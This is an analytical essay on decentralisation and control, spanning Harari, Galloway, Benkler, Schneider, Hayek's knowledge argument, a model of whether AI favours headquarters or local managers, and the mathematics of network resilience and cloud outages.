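Differences among Harari's examples weaken his argument about information networks. According to Barcelona City Council's *Nexus* (2025), a review in the city's magazine, his examples of centralised systems include tsarist Russia, Nazi Germany, Stalin's Soviet Union, China and Putin's Russia. These states have differed greatly in how much the centre decides. China, for instance, leaves a good deal of economic policy to provinces and cities. The contrast between the Soviet Union and the United States is also weak evidence for his argument, because the two countries differed in wealth, allies and property law as well as information flow. Harari identifies a plausible mechanism, but his examples can't show how large its effect was.

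The Barcelona reviewer also objects that Harari credits AI with agency and intent it lacks. The reviewer sees AI as a tool that depends on goals set by humans, and thinks people should be able to manage its risks as they have managed those of nuclear weapons for nearly eight decades.

Harari's best reply is an example from Myanmar, which he described to Spotmedia. Facebook gave its recommendation software the goal of keeping people on the site, and the software came to promote hatred and outrage because they did this well. The company's own research estimated that autoplay accounted for 53% of the videos people watched in Myanmar, and for 70% of the views of one video that spread a hate-filled conspiracy theory. By that estimate, millions of people could post, but one company's software selected more than half of what people watched. Harari says this material contributed to the massacres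 of the Rohingya minority in 2016–17, though the autoplay figures don't measure how much. Humans had set the software's goal, as the reviewer says they must, so the danger doesn't require software with intentions of its own. Nor does Harari claim that anyone at Facebook wanted to spread hatred.

### Control through technical rules

In *Protocol*, the media theorist Alexander Galloway (2004) argued that a network without a centre is still controlled, through its protocols. He compared protocols to the rules of the road, which let drivers choose their own routes but require them all to stop at red lights.

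Galloway described the internet as a combination of two opposed systems. One is TCP/IP, the pair of protocols that carries data and lets any computer contact any other directly. The other is the Domain Name System, a strict hierarchy that translates names into the numerical addresses computers use. To find www.rhizome.org, a computer first queries one of a handful of root servers, which directs it to a machine responsible for "org". That machine directs it to another, responsible for "rhizome", which supplies the address.

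Whoever runs a branch of this tree can cut off everything below it. During a lawsuit against the Swiss art group Etoy in 1999, the court could have made the group's website unreachable by removing its name from the system. Galloway added that a change at the root could make China vanish from the internet within a day, but this is too strong, since numerical addresses would still work and Chinese networks could run their own name servers. *Decentralisation*, an article in Internet Policy Review, reports that many writers now similarly attribute the power of governments and companies over the internet to the network being decentralised, in Baran's sense, but not distributed.

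Galloway found control even in TCP/IP, because two machines can communicate only if they follow the same rules. A network has to impose uniform standards to be open to everyone, and it excludes anyone who refuses them. So he rejected the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's view that companies and courts were bringing an originally free internet under control, writing that "control has existed from the beginning."

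Galloway uses "control" for two different things. TCP/IP restricts everyone equally, as grammar restricts speakers, and lets nobody cut others off. The domain name system does give its operators that power, which is the kind of control libertarians fear. Still, someone has to write even the most neutral rules. Galloway credits the internet's standards bodies with openness and extensive public discussion, and Szabo's plan to replace intermediaries with protocols would need a similar body to decide who may revise those protocols.

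### New points of control

Yochai Benkler, a law professor at Harvard, takes a view closer to Lessig's. In *Degrees of Freedom, Dimensions of Power* (2016), he argues that the early internet did spread power, but that its protocols were only part of the reason. American law made telephone companies share their copper lines, so more than 5,000 firms could sell internet access. Personal computers ran software from anyone, and volunteers wrote much of it.

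Two cases show what changed. In March 2000, AOL tried to withdraw Gnutella, a file-sharing program that two employees had released the day before, but the code was already public under a free licence and other people kept developing it. In February 2014, Apple rejected a game that mocked the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un from its app store, the normal way to get software onto an iPhone. The internet's basic protocol was as open as before, but Apple could now block software through a store that ran on top of it.

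Benkler found others in mobile networks, home broadband, cloud computing, the use of personal data to influence behaviour, and copy protection built into web browsers. In 2009, Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* from customers' Kindles because the seller lacked the rights to the book. Storing data in one place also makes it easier for outsiders to obtain, as when America's National Security Agency broke into the cloud storage of Google and Yahoo and collected millions of records. Technical freedom may not be enough to prevent this kind of concentration. Owners of Android phones could install apps from outside the official stores, but most seem not to have done so.

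Benkler defines power as the ability to change someone else's behaviour, beliefs, outcomes or circumstances. He thinks neither centralised nor decentralised power is good in itself, because a central power may be a legitimate state or a tyranny, and dispersed power may belong to citizens or criminals. Since he thinks nobody can abolish power, he aims for "diversity of constraint". Governments, companies and self-governing groups constrain people in different ways, so a person blocked by one can look for a way round through another.

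His remedies include strong encryption controlled by users, wireless networks that users own and share, and rules that forbid broadband companies to discriminate between services. He also suggests using a blockchain to record how the powerful use their power. Tampering would be obvious unless someone changed every copy at once, and nobody would have to trust a central auditor. But he notes that institutions would still have to act on the record.

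Benkler also reports that the share of adult American internet users who had uploaded videos more than doubled between 2009 and 2013, to about a third. More people were producing content even as a few companies came to own the means of distribution.

Matthew Hindman, in *The Internet Trap* (Princeton University Press, 2018), argues that the internet has concentrated audiences, although it was expected to break them up, because tiny advantages in attracting users grow over time. He treats "stickiness", a site's ability to hold and accumulate attention, as crucial. According to a review of the book in a journal of the American Library Association, Google's research found that faster loading and extra services such as email and maps increase stickiness.

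A small advantage in growth rate compounds quickly. If two sites start with equal audiences, and one grows by 2% a month and the other by 1%, after ten years the first will have 1.02¹²⁰ / 1.01¹²⁰, or about 3.3 times, as many users as the second, without ever blocking its rival. Anyone was free to publish online, but the same review reports that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Yahoo captured a third of all web traffic, and that Google and Facebook took almost 75% of digital advertising revenue in the United States. The Nakamoto coefficient for that advertising market was therefore at most 2.

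### Schneider on an incomplete ambition

In *Decentralization* (2019), the media scholar Nathan Schneider asked why enthusiasm for decentralisation survives such disappointments. He compared how political scientists, internet engineers and blockchain developers use the word, and concluded that it serves less as a technical term than as a way of directing attention. Its vagueness is useful because it lets popes, anarchists, hackers and bankers support the same ambition. But people watching one part of a system become dispersed may not notice power concentrating in another.

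His examples come from several fields. Anyone can run an email server, but convenience drew users to a few providers such as Google and Yahoo. Torvalds designed Git, a tool for tracking changes to software, so that each programmer could keep a full copy of a project. Most programmers now use it through GitHub, which Microsoft bought for $7.5 billion in 2018. After a thief exploited a bug in the DAO, an investment fund that ran as software on Ethereum, the network's users effectively reversed the theft, largely because of Buterin's personal authority. Researchers found that creating more local districts in Uganda could strengthen the national government and leave minorities with less influence.

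People also tend to misjudge where centralisation will emerge. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, worried in 1999 that the Domain Name System was its "Achilles' heel", and thought the web was too big for one company to dominate. Schneider observes that the name system has rarely caused trouble since, whereas Google and Facebook came to dominate advertising and the way people get their news.

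Schneider writes that decentralisation in one part of a system "consistently coincides" with centralisation in another. His survey of chosen cases can't establish that, because it doesn't count the systems that stayed decentralised. His examples also leave out some of what users gained. A programmer who dislikes GitHub can take a full copy of the code elsewhere, which would be impossible if the only copy were on Microsoft's machines.

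His practical advice doesn't depend on the stronger claim. He says people who want to decentralise something should specify which part they mean, anticipate where a new centre will form, and plan how to hold it accountable. He recommends learning from the separation of powers, competition law, cooperatives and Elinor Ostrom's studies of shared resources. He suggests that the US Federal Reserve, which Bitcoin's inventor wanted to replace, is arguably more accountable to the common good than Bitcoin's miners. In Hirschman's terms, he thinks decentralisers concentrate on exit and neglect voice.

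### The two accounts compared

| Question | Technologists and libertarians | Scholars of information networks |
|---|---|---|
| What should people spread? | Ownership, entry and the technology itself | Decisions, and the power to check whoever makes them |
| Why? | Someone will capture any centre, and open entry produces more experiments | Every centre makes mistakes and may abuse its power |
| What replaces the centre? | Markets, protocols and the freedom to leave | Several institutions that limit one another |
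| How do people correct errors? | They leave, compete, or inspect and copy the code | They use courts, elections, science and a free press |
| What goes wrong without a centre? | Little that free people cannot settle themselves | Communities split, or a new centre forms that answers to nobody |

The two sides agree on more than the table suggests. Both expect a single unchecked centre to go wrong. Harari's explanation of the Soviet collapse is close to the argument Andreessen takes from Hayek, and the Cypherpunks would have welcomed Benkler's support for encryption and free software. Szabo conceded that no protocol entirely removes the need for trust.

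Raymond and Harari differ most over how people correct errors. Raymond expected a crowd of volunteers to find the faults in a program, whereas Harari expects truth to lose in open competition with falsehood. Both could be right about their own subjects. A fault in a program usually makes something stop working, and the person it affects wants it repaired. A false belief about a foreign people may do the believer no harm and even be enjoyable. Open competition should work best where mistakes are easy to recognise and hurt the people who make them. On that reasoning, users will drop an AI model that writes faulty code sooner than one that flatters their politics. Experiments on group learning can test parts of this argument more directly than history can.

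The scholars also use different kinds of evidence. Harari interprets selected historical episodes, Hindman measures audiences, Galloway reads technical standards, and Benkler and Schneider rely mainly on cases. Hindman's finding that online attention is concentrated therefore has firmer support than Harari's general claim that truth loses to falsehood when the two compete freely.

A libertarian could object that courts, universities and regulators are also centres that someone can capture, and Andreessen believes many institutions already have been. The scholars answer that several such institutions should check one another. Harari's remarks on Russia and Venezuela show that these checks can fail, because an elected ruler may take over the courts and the press one after another. But he doubts that technology alone would do better. For example, a government that controlled most of the participants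 in a blockchain could rewrite the records.

Barlow expected people online to develop their own form of government without a centre. Schneider agrees that some authority will emerge, but expects it to be unaccountable if nobody plans for it. Harari fears that no common authority will emerge. Schneider therefore wants better control over whatever centre appears, while Harari wants to preserve enough common feeling for people to accept one another's decisions.

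## Whether AI lets a centre use local knowledge

Harari explains the Soviet collapse by arguing that officials at the centre could not process all the information that reached them. A similar but more exact argument appeared earlier in economics. In the 1930s, the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board could run an economy by setting prices and correcting them by trial and error whenever shortages or surpluses appeared. Friedrich Hayek replied that no board could have the knowledge this requires. His reply became one of the main arguments for decentralising the power to decide how to use resources, whether in one firm or in a whole economy. But it depends on how much information a centre can collect and process, and AI may change both.

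### Hayek's argument

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) granted that planning would be a matter of pure logic for someone who knew every resource and everybody's preferences, but nobody knows all this. Experts may have most scientific knowledge, but a lot of useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper makes a living by knowing which steamers will sail half-empty, and somebody else knows of a machine standing idle.

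Such knowledge is hard to send to a centre. It goes out of date quickly, and Hayek thought economic problems arise only because circumstances keep changing. Statistics leave it out because they lump together items that differ in location and quality, and the right decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that decisions must be left to the "man on the spot".

That person also has to fit his decisions in with everyone else's, and Hayek relied on prices for this. If a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises. Users of tin then economise and makers of substitutes produce more, though hardly any of them know what happened. They only need to know that tin has become scarcer, and they can learn that from the price without anyone having to gather the other facts.

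The philosopher Michael Polanyi later described another obstacle: "we can know more than we can tell" (quoted in *Hivemind*, a 2026 proposal for sharing knowledge inside organisations). Economists call such knowledge tacit. A shipper could describe a half-empty steamer, though the news would soon be stale, but a baker may be unable to explain how she knows that dough is ready. Faster communication would help a centre use the shipper's knowledge, but to use the baker's it would need a machine that can learn by watching her.

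Hayek accepted that it was "just conceptually possible" for a single mind with all the information to reach the same solution as a market. Better technology could therefore weaken his objection to central planning.

### A headquarters and two cafés

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that sufficiently powerful AI would greatly weaken the case for leaving decisions to people with local knowledge. It uses the property-rights theory of the firm. According to this theory, no contract can cover every contingency, so the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves open. Ownership also affects effort, because people invest more in a business if owning its assets gives them something to fall back on when negotiations fail.

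One example in the paper is a café chain with a headquarters and local managers. Each café has two assets, and neither is useful without the other. Either side can own the premises, while the local knowledge starts out in the manager's head. The parties first settle who owns each asset. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning the neighbourhood's tastes.

Finally, they divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Each party receives what its arrival would add, averaged over all the orders in which the parties could arrive. With two managers and headquarters, each manager arrives before headquarters in half of the orders, and is then credited only with what she can do alone. She finds only headquarters there in one sixth of the orders, and both of the others in one third.

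In this invented example, an extra unit of a manager's effort adds $120 when all three parties work together, $60 when she and headquarters run only her café, and $12 when she runs it alone. Each further unit costs her about a dollar more than the last, so *x* units cost *x*²/2 dollars.

If the managers own the premises, each gains 12/2 + 60/6 + 120/3 = $56 from an extra unit of effort. Each therefore puts in 56 units, and her café earns 56 × 120 − 56²/2 = $5,152 after the cost of her effort. Together, the two cafés earn $10,304.

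If headquarters owns the premises but cannot obtain the managers' knowledge, a manager on her own has no café to run. She gains only 60/6 + 120/3 = $50 from an extra unit of effort, so she puts in less, and the two cafés earn $9,500. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig prove that the managers should own the premises whenever their knowledge can't be transferred, which is their version of Hayek's conclusion.

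AI can change the answer in two ways. It can codify tacit knowledge, for example by learning from recordings of skilled people at work, so that headquarters can own the knowledge along with the premises. It can also increase the number of cafés that headquarters can process at once. With both abilities, headquarters can coordinate the two cafés even if only one manager is cooperating. This raises the value of her effort in that case from $60 to $120, so she gains 120/6 + 120/3 = $60 from an extra unit.

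| What headquarters can do | Earnings if managers own the cafés | Earnings if headquarters owns them |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot obtain the managers' knowledge | $10,304 | $9,500 |
| Can obtain it, but can process only one café | $10,304 | $9,400 |
| Can obtain it and process both cafés | $10,304 | $10,800 |

The middle row is based on the harsh assumption that when headquarters owns a café it can't process, that manager's work with headquarters alone has no value. If her effort kept its ordinary value of $60 there, the total would be $10,150, still slightly less than the managers earn as owners.

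The general rule uses two quantities. The coordination multiplier λ is the factor by which joint direction raises the value of effort (here 120/60 = 2), and local autonomy α is the share of the ordinary value that a manager can achieve alone (12/60 = 0.2). With two cafés, headquarters should own both if λ > 1 + 3α, which is 1.6 here. With *N* managers and the capacity to process *K* cafés, the condition is

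λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

If headquarters can process only one of two cafés, λ would have to exceed 3.2. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because central ownership can also be better below the threshold if it leads headquarters to put in valuable effort of its own. The café example leaves out that effort.

### Predictions and early evidence

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They cite the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields, whose headquarters used a system in the 1980s to tell each shop when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. Its co-founder said the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began linking its stores to head office by satellite in 1987, and central managers decided what each store stocked. In American retailing as a whole,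 the four largest firms' share rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%.

All of this began long before today's AI, and the retail figures are weak evidence for the mechanism. A chain can grow because it buys more cheaply, and a large firm may still leave its managers free to decide. Studies of how firms work internally are more useful. One by Eva Labro, Mark Lang and Jim Omartian, summarised by the Kenan Institute, used data on more than 25,000 American factories. Headquarters delegated fewer decisions to local managers where factories made more use of predictive analytics, software that forecasts from a plant's data. This may be partly because firms that want central control have more reason to buy such software.

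Earlier technologies have both centralised and decentralised decisions. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, in *The distinct effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on firm organization*, studied firms in the United States and seven European countries. Plant managers and workers had more autonomy where software helped them with their own tasks, and less where firms used data networks. This is probably because the software helped people solve problems themselves, while the networks made it easier to refer problems upwards. AI can do both, so these results don't show which effect will be larger.

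### When the managers have AI too

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the published response to the paper, the economist Avi Goldfarb agrees that AI may centralise power but gives three reasons why it could decentralise power instead.

- Much tacit knowledge is at headquarters. In a franchise, the local routines are already in a manual, while the skills of marketing and managing suppliers belong to the centre. If AI codifies those skills, the franchisee may no longer need the franchiser.
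- AI gives individuals abilities that only large organisations used to have. A restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock as a chain does. In one experiment Goldfarb cites, individuals with AI matched teams without it.
- AI may spread quickly. By late 2024, 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI.

To include this argument in the café example, suppose AI doubles what a manager can achieve alone, from $12 to $24 per unit of effort, so that α rises to 0.4. As an owner she now gains 24/2 + 60/6 + 120/3 = $62 from an extra unit, compared with $60 under headquarters. The two cafés earn $11,036 if the managers own them and $10,800 if headquarters does, even though headquarters can still obtain and process everything. With λ at 2, managers become the better owners once α passes one third. The same model can support either conclusion, depending on which AI improves more,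 coordination or independent work.

In slides for a workshop in September 2025, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson answered "maybe" to the suggestion that AI could empower the periphery as much as the centre, but pointed to evidence that single AI agents outperform complicated teams of agents. That evidence doesn't settle the matter, because it concerns how to arrange software for a task, and a café owner can use a single agent just as well as a headquarters can.

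*Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) describes a trial in which a company gave more than 5,000 customer-support workers an assistant trained on the conversations of its most successful staff. Productivity rose by 15% on average, and novices and less skilled workers gained most. The company had codified its best workers' tacit habits in a tool it controlled, but the tool passed that knowledge out to other workers, who used it on the spot.

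Goldfarb doesn't think decentralisation is always good, since it could also give more people the means for cyberattacks and misinformation. He also has "quibbles" with drawing conclusions about Hayek and socialism from a model of one firm. Such doubts are reasonable because the model has no market prices, so it covers Hayek's claim about who should decide but not his account of how people in different firms coordinate.

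### Knowledge a centre may not get

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several conditions that would keep decisions local. AI may do badly in rare situations with little data, or at tasks that require reading a face or handling an object. Signals take time to travel, so a rover on Mars has to act on its own. The law may require a human decision, or people may want one, as in criminal sentencing. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the limits on AI's abilities to shrink, because their subject is AI that can do all human cognitive work.

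They also accept that local decisions may be better in times of turbulence and innovation. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey develops this point in the IMF's *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025). Japan's closely coordinated firms were very good at improving known processes, and by 1980 Japanese car workers were 17% more productive than American ones. The same coordination contributed to Japan's stall when innovation moved to software.

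Followers of Hayek go further and argue that some knowledge doesn't exist until people act. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, borrows an example from the economist Lynne Kiesling. Few people can say in advance what they would pay for a can of sparkling water. They find out when they face the choice, perhaps at an airport with a free fountain nearby or after walking five miles in the heat. But a shop with records of many such purchases can forecast its sales on a hot day, and Davidson accepts that AI can help it do so.

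The argument is stronger for new products. In the Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, Alex Chalmers describes the launch of the Walkman in 1979. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, and the rest of the company objected, but its co-founder Akio Morita went ahead. People couldn't report a wish for something they had never used. The case shows the danger of having only one planner, because if that planner had believed the surveys, no rival could have proved them wrong. It doesn't show that innovation needs small firms, since Morita made the decision from the top of a large company.

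People may also have reasons not to disclose what they know. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* reports that workers begin to withhold knowledge when they expect others to reuse it against them. *Hivemind* attributes most unshared knowledge to innocent causes, such as being too busy or not knowing who would benefit, although deliberate hiding is also widespread. An AI assistant that asked good questions at the right moment might overcome the innocent causes, and collecting sales records requires little cooperation from anyone. Deliberate hiding is harder to overcome. In the café model, the manager keeps receiving her share after headquarters has obtained her knowledge. But if headquarters could then replace her with someone cheaper, she would have good reason to withhold it.

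Simulations have not shown how well a planner could discover such things. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) compares planners with markets, but acknowledges that its experiment does not yet give them "a common discovery problem". A planner that is given the facts a market has to find does not face the difficulty Hayek described.

### Designed and emergent order

The Cosmos Institute, which trains technologists in philosophy, makes a broader case for decentralised AI in *The Philosophical Roots of Decentralized AI*. The essay uses two Greek words that Hayek also used. *Taxis* is order that someone designs, such as an army's. *Cosmos* is order that emerges from many people's separate actions, as in a language or a market. The essay argues that emergent orders are better at creating knowledge, because they run more experiments at once, and at protecting it,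 because rivals keep challenging accepted ideas. Emergent orders also let people use what they know without having to explain it.

Chalmers concludes that central planning is "epistemologically impossible", even for an AI. This is a stronger claim than the one in Hayek's essay, and it is hard to reconcile with a later passage where Chalmers says that AI agents taking part in markets could absorb people's tacit knowledge. If they can, the owner of a great many agents might collect a lot of it. Chalmers also gives self-driving cars as an example of machines acquiring a skill that Polanyi thought theory could not replace, but he replies that judging people is different in kind from driving. The more important objection comes from a reader's comment on the Cosmos Institute site, which says that the argument may rule out a totally planned economy, but not one that is far more centralised than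 today's.

Most real economies mix designed and emergent order, since firms are designed organisations that trade in an emergent market. Davidson argues that firms can plan only because outside markets give them prices. He cites General Motors, which had built elaborate controls to send local information to its head office. In a 1924 downturn, the company discovered that it had no reliable data on sales of its own cars. It then required dealers to report their sales and hired an outside firm to supply figures on new registrations. The episode supports Davidson's view that a firm needs outside information, but it also shows that a centre can fill gaps in its knowledge by collecting more data.

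### Markets that centralise information

The economist Daron Acemoglu, writing for Project Syndicate in 2023, distinguished two challenges that AI poses to Hayek. One is the hope that AI could plan an economy better than markets do. Acemoglu considers this superficial, partly because a planner with good information may use it badly. Stalin had enough information to allocate grain differently in the early 1930s, but he used it to extract as much as possible from Ukraine, and five million people died in the famine.

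Acemoglu's second challenge is that markets for AI may centralise information. A few companies build the leading models, control over data makes it hard for others to enter, and a large share of humanity could end up getting its information from the same model. Acemoglu named Google and Microsoft as the leaders, which is out of date now that OpenAI and Anthropic are among the largest developers, but his argument depends only on there being few firms. Hayek assumed that private firms would leave knowledge and decisions dispersed, but he might have accepted part of Acemoglu's argument, since he described monopoly as a "halfway house" between central planning and competition.

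Acemoglu still wants decentralisation but thinks it may require regulation, which Hayek's admirers have usually opposed. He doesn't say which rules he has in mind. A regulator who tried to decide how many AI developers there should be, or what each should build, would also face Hayek's knowledge problem.

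## How a network's shape decides what breaks it

A headquarters with all its café managers' knowledge may make better decisions than they do, but if its computers fail, every café can stop operating at once. How far the damage spreads depends on the network's shape and the cause of the failure.

*The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) describes incidents that illustrate three threats. A *random failure* hits parts regardless of their importance. In October, an underground cable fault cut the main power supply to one of Google's London data centres, which disrupted banks, courts and hospitals for about six hours. In a *targeted attack*, someone chooses which parts to destroy. In March, drones struck several data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. In a *common-cause failure*, a single fault disables many parts.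 In February, a clean-up program at the internet company Cloudflare treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything, and withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses before engineers reversed the change.

### How much redundancy a mesh needs

Baran simulated the first two threats on a square array of 324 stations, each with the same chance of destruction, and counted the survivors still connected to the largest group. He varied the redundancy level, roughly the number of links per station. Level 1 has the fewest links that can hold the network together, and level 3 has three times as many.

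If an attack destroys half the stations, no wiring can keep more than half of them in service. Baran wanted to know how many of the surviving stations would lose contact. Networks with little redundancy broke up under light attack. At a redundancy level of about 3, the loss beyond the destroyed stations was negligible even under very heavy attack, and going beyond level 4 gained little. Each mesh withstood increasingly heavy attacks up to a certain point and then deteriorated quickly.

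Links did not need to be nearly as reliable as stations. When every station worked, having links out of service half the time did the network little harm. This required stations to be able to look for new routes after the damage. When Baran gave each pair of stations three fixed, separate paths, even slightly unreliable parts markedly weakened the network.

An attacker might prefer to cut the mesh in two. Suppose 32 links cross the dividing line and each weapon has a 50% chance of destroying its target. With nine weapons per link, or 288 in all, the chance of cutting every link is (1 − 0.5⁹)³², or about 94%. Each half could still work as a separate network.

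These results assume that one station's destruction doesn't make another's more likely. Baran (1962) had stated this condition in *On Distributed Communications Networks*, writing that adding parts at a steady rate can improve reliability exponentially, but only if the disturbances affecting them are independent.

### The breaking point under random failure

Physicists later calculated the breaking point of networks whose links connect nodes at random. A node is any station, computer or other member of the network, and its degree is the number of links it has.

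A large connected group can exist only if a node reached by following a link has, on average, at least one other link leading out. Nodes with many links are easier to reach this way, so the nodes reached have a higher average degree (number of links) than the network as a whole. This higher average, κ, equals the mean squared degree divided by the mean degree. The large group exists as long as κ is above 2, which allows for one link in and one link out.

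Now remove a random fraction *f* of the nodes. The link that led to a surviving node is still there, and each of its other κ − 1 links survives with probability 1 − *f*. The new value of κ is therefore 1 + (κ − 1)(1 − *f*). Setting this equal to 2 gives the threshold that Cohen, Erez and colleagues, in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, derived:

*f* = 1 − 1/(κ − 1).

In a large random network with a mean degree of 4, the degrees follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The mean squared degree is 4² + 4 = 20, so κ = 20/4 = 5 and *f* = 1 − 1/(5 − 1) = 0.75. The network breaks into small fragments only after losing three-quarters of its nodes.

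The threshold makes the network sound safer than it is, because it marks the point at which the large group disappears completely. After 70% of the nodes have failed, the largest group contains only about 9% of the original nodes. The formula also doesn't fit Baran's mesh, because his stations link to their neighbours, and a grid like that breaks up sooner than a random network with the same number of links.

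### Hubs survive accidents better than attacks

A few nodes with very many links greatly raise κ, because squaring their link counts gives them extra weight. Cohen and colleagues assumed that the internet had such hubs and estimated κ as roughly the cube root of the number of nodes. For a million nodes, κ is about 100, and the threshold for random failure is about 99%.

This resilience has a drawback. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared two simulated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. One had random links. The other grew one node at a time, and new nodes were more likely to link to those that already had many links, which produced hubs.

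When 5% of the nodes in the hub network failed at random, the average shortest path between nodes did not change, because most nodes have only a few links and random failures rarely hit a hub. When the 5% with the most links were removed instead, the average path doubled, and after about 18% were removed the network broke into fragments. On a map of 6,209 internet nodes, removing only about 3% in this way was enough to fragment the network. Cohen, Erez and colleagues point out in *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* that an attack becomes disruptive even before the network reaches the threshold where it fragments.

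Albert and colleagues' figure of 28% for the random network's breaking point is doubtful, because the network's mean degree is 4 and the formula gives 75%. *Network resilience* (2020), a review of the field, gives the same formula for random networks in the simpler form 1 − 1/(mean degree). The contrast between accidents and attacks in the hub network doesn't depend on the 28% figure.

### Why the internet's cables are not built that way

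Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, objected that the number of links each node has doesn't determine a network's shape. They drew four small networks with the same list of link counts. In some, the nodes with the most links held the network together. In another, those nodes were at the edge, where losing one would disconnect only the users attached to it.

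They argued that the real internet resembles the last of these. A router, the machine that forwards internet traffic, can handle only so much data per second, so it can have many slow connections or a few fast ones. Long cables are expensive, so engineers combine traffic before sending it across a country. Because of these two constraints, the busiest routers sit in the core and have few links each. Abilene, an American academic network whose exact layout was public, was a sparse mesh of fast links between routers in 11 cities, with no hubs in its core.

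Doyle and colleagues also calculated how much traffic their small networks could carry. The one modelled on Abilene could carry 576 gigabits per second, while the one with central hubs could carry only 4.9 because its hubs became bottlenecks. Even undamaged, the hub network carried less traffic than the other did after substantial damage.

This is convincing for cables and routers because it rests on a real layout and on engineering limits missing from the hub model. It is less decisive against the map Albert and colleagues used, which showed connections between whole networks rather than routers. Doyle and colleagues note that physical limits matter less in the layers above the cables. Web pages can link to one another freely, and no physical limit prevents a million websites from using the same company to deliver their pages.

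They traced the internet's real weakness to parts that "fail on", meaning they keep running but behave wrongly. Routers can easily work around a machine that stops responding, but a hijacked machine can use the same protocols to spread a worm or flood a website with requests.

AI services can fail without being attacked. In August 2025, a routing error at Anthropic began sending some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The service stayed up, but some of its answers were worse, and checking that the servers were responding would not have revealed the problem.

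### When two networks need each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need power. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) uses this example to show how one failed power station can black out more than half of a system. The servers that station supplied stop, then the stations those servers controlled shut down, which stops more servers.

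Buldyrev and colleagues had introduced the model in a paper with the same title, *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009), published in Nature in 2010. In the model, each node in one network depends on a partner in the other. If either node fails or loses contact with the main group in its own network, both stop working.

Suppose both are random networks with a mean degree of 4. After a random fraction *f* of the nodes in one network fails, the share *S* of pairs still working satisfies

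*S* = (1 − *f*)(1 − e^(−4*S*))².

The first factor is the chance that a pair survives the original shock. The bracket is the chance that a node has a link to the working group, and the square is there because both partners need one. Solving the equation and comparing the result with a single network gives these figures:

| Nodes that fail at first | Still working in a single network | Still working in each of two interdependent networks |
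|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 60% | 26% | 0% |

The threshold for collapse falls from 75% for a single network to just under 39% for an interdependent pair. A single network shrinks gradually towards nothing, but the pair collapses completely with little warning, when nearly a third of its nodes are still working. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) describes the same difference between continuous and abrupt decline.

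A wide spread in the number of links per node protects a single network against random failure, but Buldyrev and colleagues found that it makes interdependent networks more vulnerable. A hub in one network may depend on a node with very few links in another, and it fails when that node does. The model assumes that a node always fails with its partner, whereas many real parts have batteries or a second supplier. When fewer nodes depend on a partner, the collapse can become gradual again.

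### The price of having no trusted centre

Some faulty participants send false messages instead of going silent. If everyone trusts a hub, they can accept its version of events. Without a hub, the honest participants must reach agreement even though a liar may tell each of them something different. Computer scientists call the ability to do this Byzantine fault tolerance, after a thought experiment about Byzantine generals, some of them traitors, who must agree on whether to attack.

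The standard result is that a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 participants to tolerate *f* liars, where *f* is now a number of participants, not a fraction. In a group of *n*, all *f* liars may refuse to reply, so an honest participant must be able to decide after hearing from *n* − *f*. But the *f* who haven't replied may be honest participants with slow connections, in which case all *f* liars are among those who replied. The *n* − 2*f* honest replies must outnumber the *f* false ones, so *n* must be greater than 3*f*.

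Four participants can therefore tolerate one liar, and 100 can tolerate 33. If faulty participants only went silent, 2*f* + 1 participants would be enough, so three could tolerate one fault. Tolerating liars also takes more communication. If everyone sends a message to everyone else, four participants exchange 12 messages in a round and 100 exchange 9,900. Digital signatures and guaranteed delivery times can reduce the number of participants required, but the need for extra participants and messages helps to explain why people running volunteer projects are tempted to keep a central coordinator.

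The guarantee also depends on who controls the participants and what software they run. If 40 of the 100 run the same flawed program, one bug can push the number of faulty participants past the limit of 33. One person who secretly controls 34 participants can do the same.

### Outages of AI services

Large AI services run on many machines, so they can usually survive the random loss of a few. Spreading the machines over several buildings gives less protection against an attacker who can reach every building. After the drone strikes in the Gulf, AWS customers had to move their work to other data centres, and further drone activity disrupted the region weeks later. According to Haranas, software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems caused more of the major cloud incidents of 2026 than cyberattacks did.

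The AWS outage of 19–20 October 2025 shows how a small fault can spread through services that depend on one another. InfoQ (2025) traces it to a race condition, a flaw that causes trouble only when two processes run in an unlucky order, in the automated system that managed network addresses for DynamoDB, an AWS database. Other AWS services that relied on the database also failed, including the one that starts new virtual machines. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* reports that the database had high error rates for just under three hours, but that the whole disruption lasted about fourteen and a half. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) lists Slack and Snapchat among the services affected.

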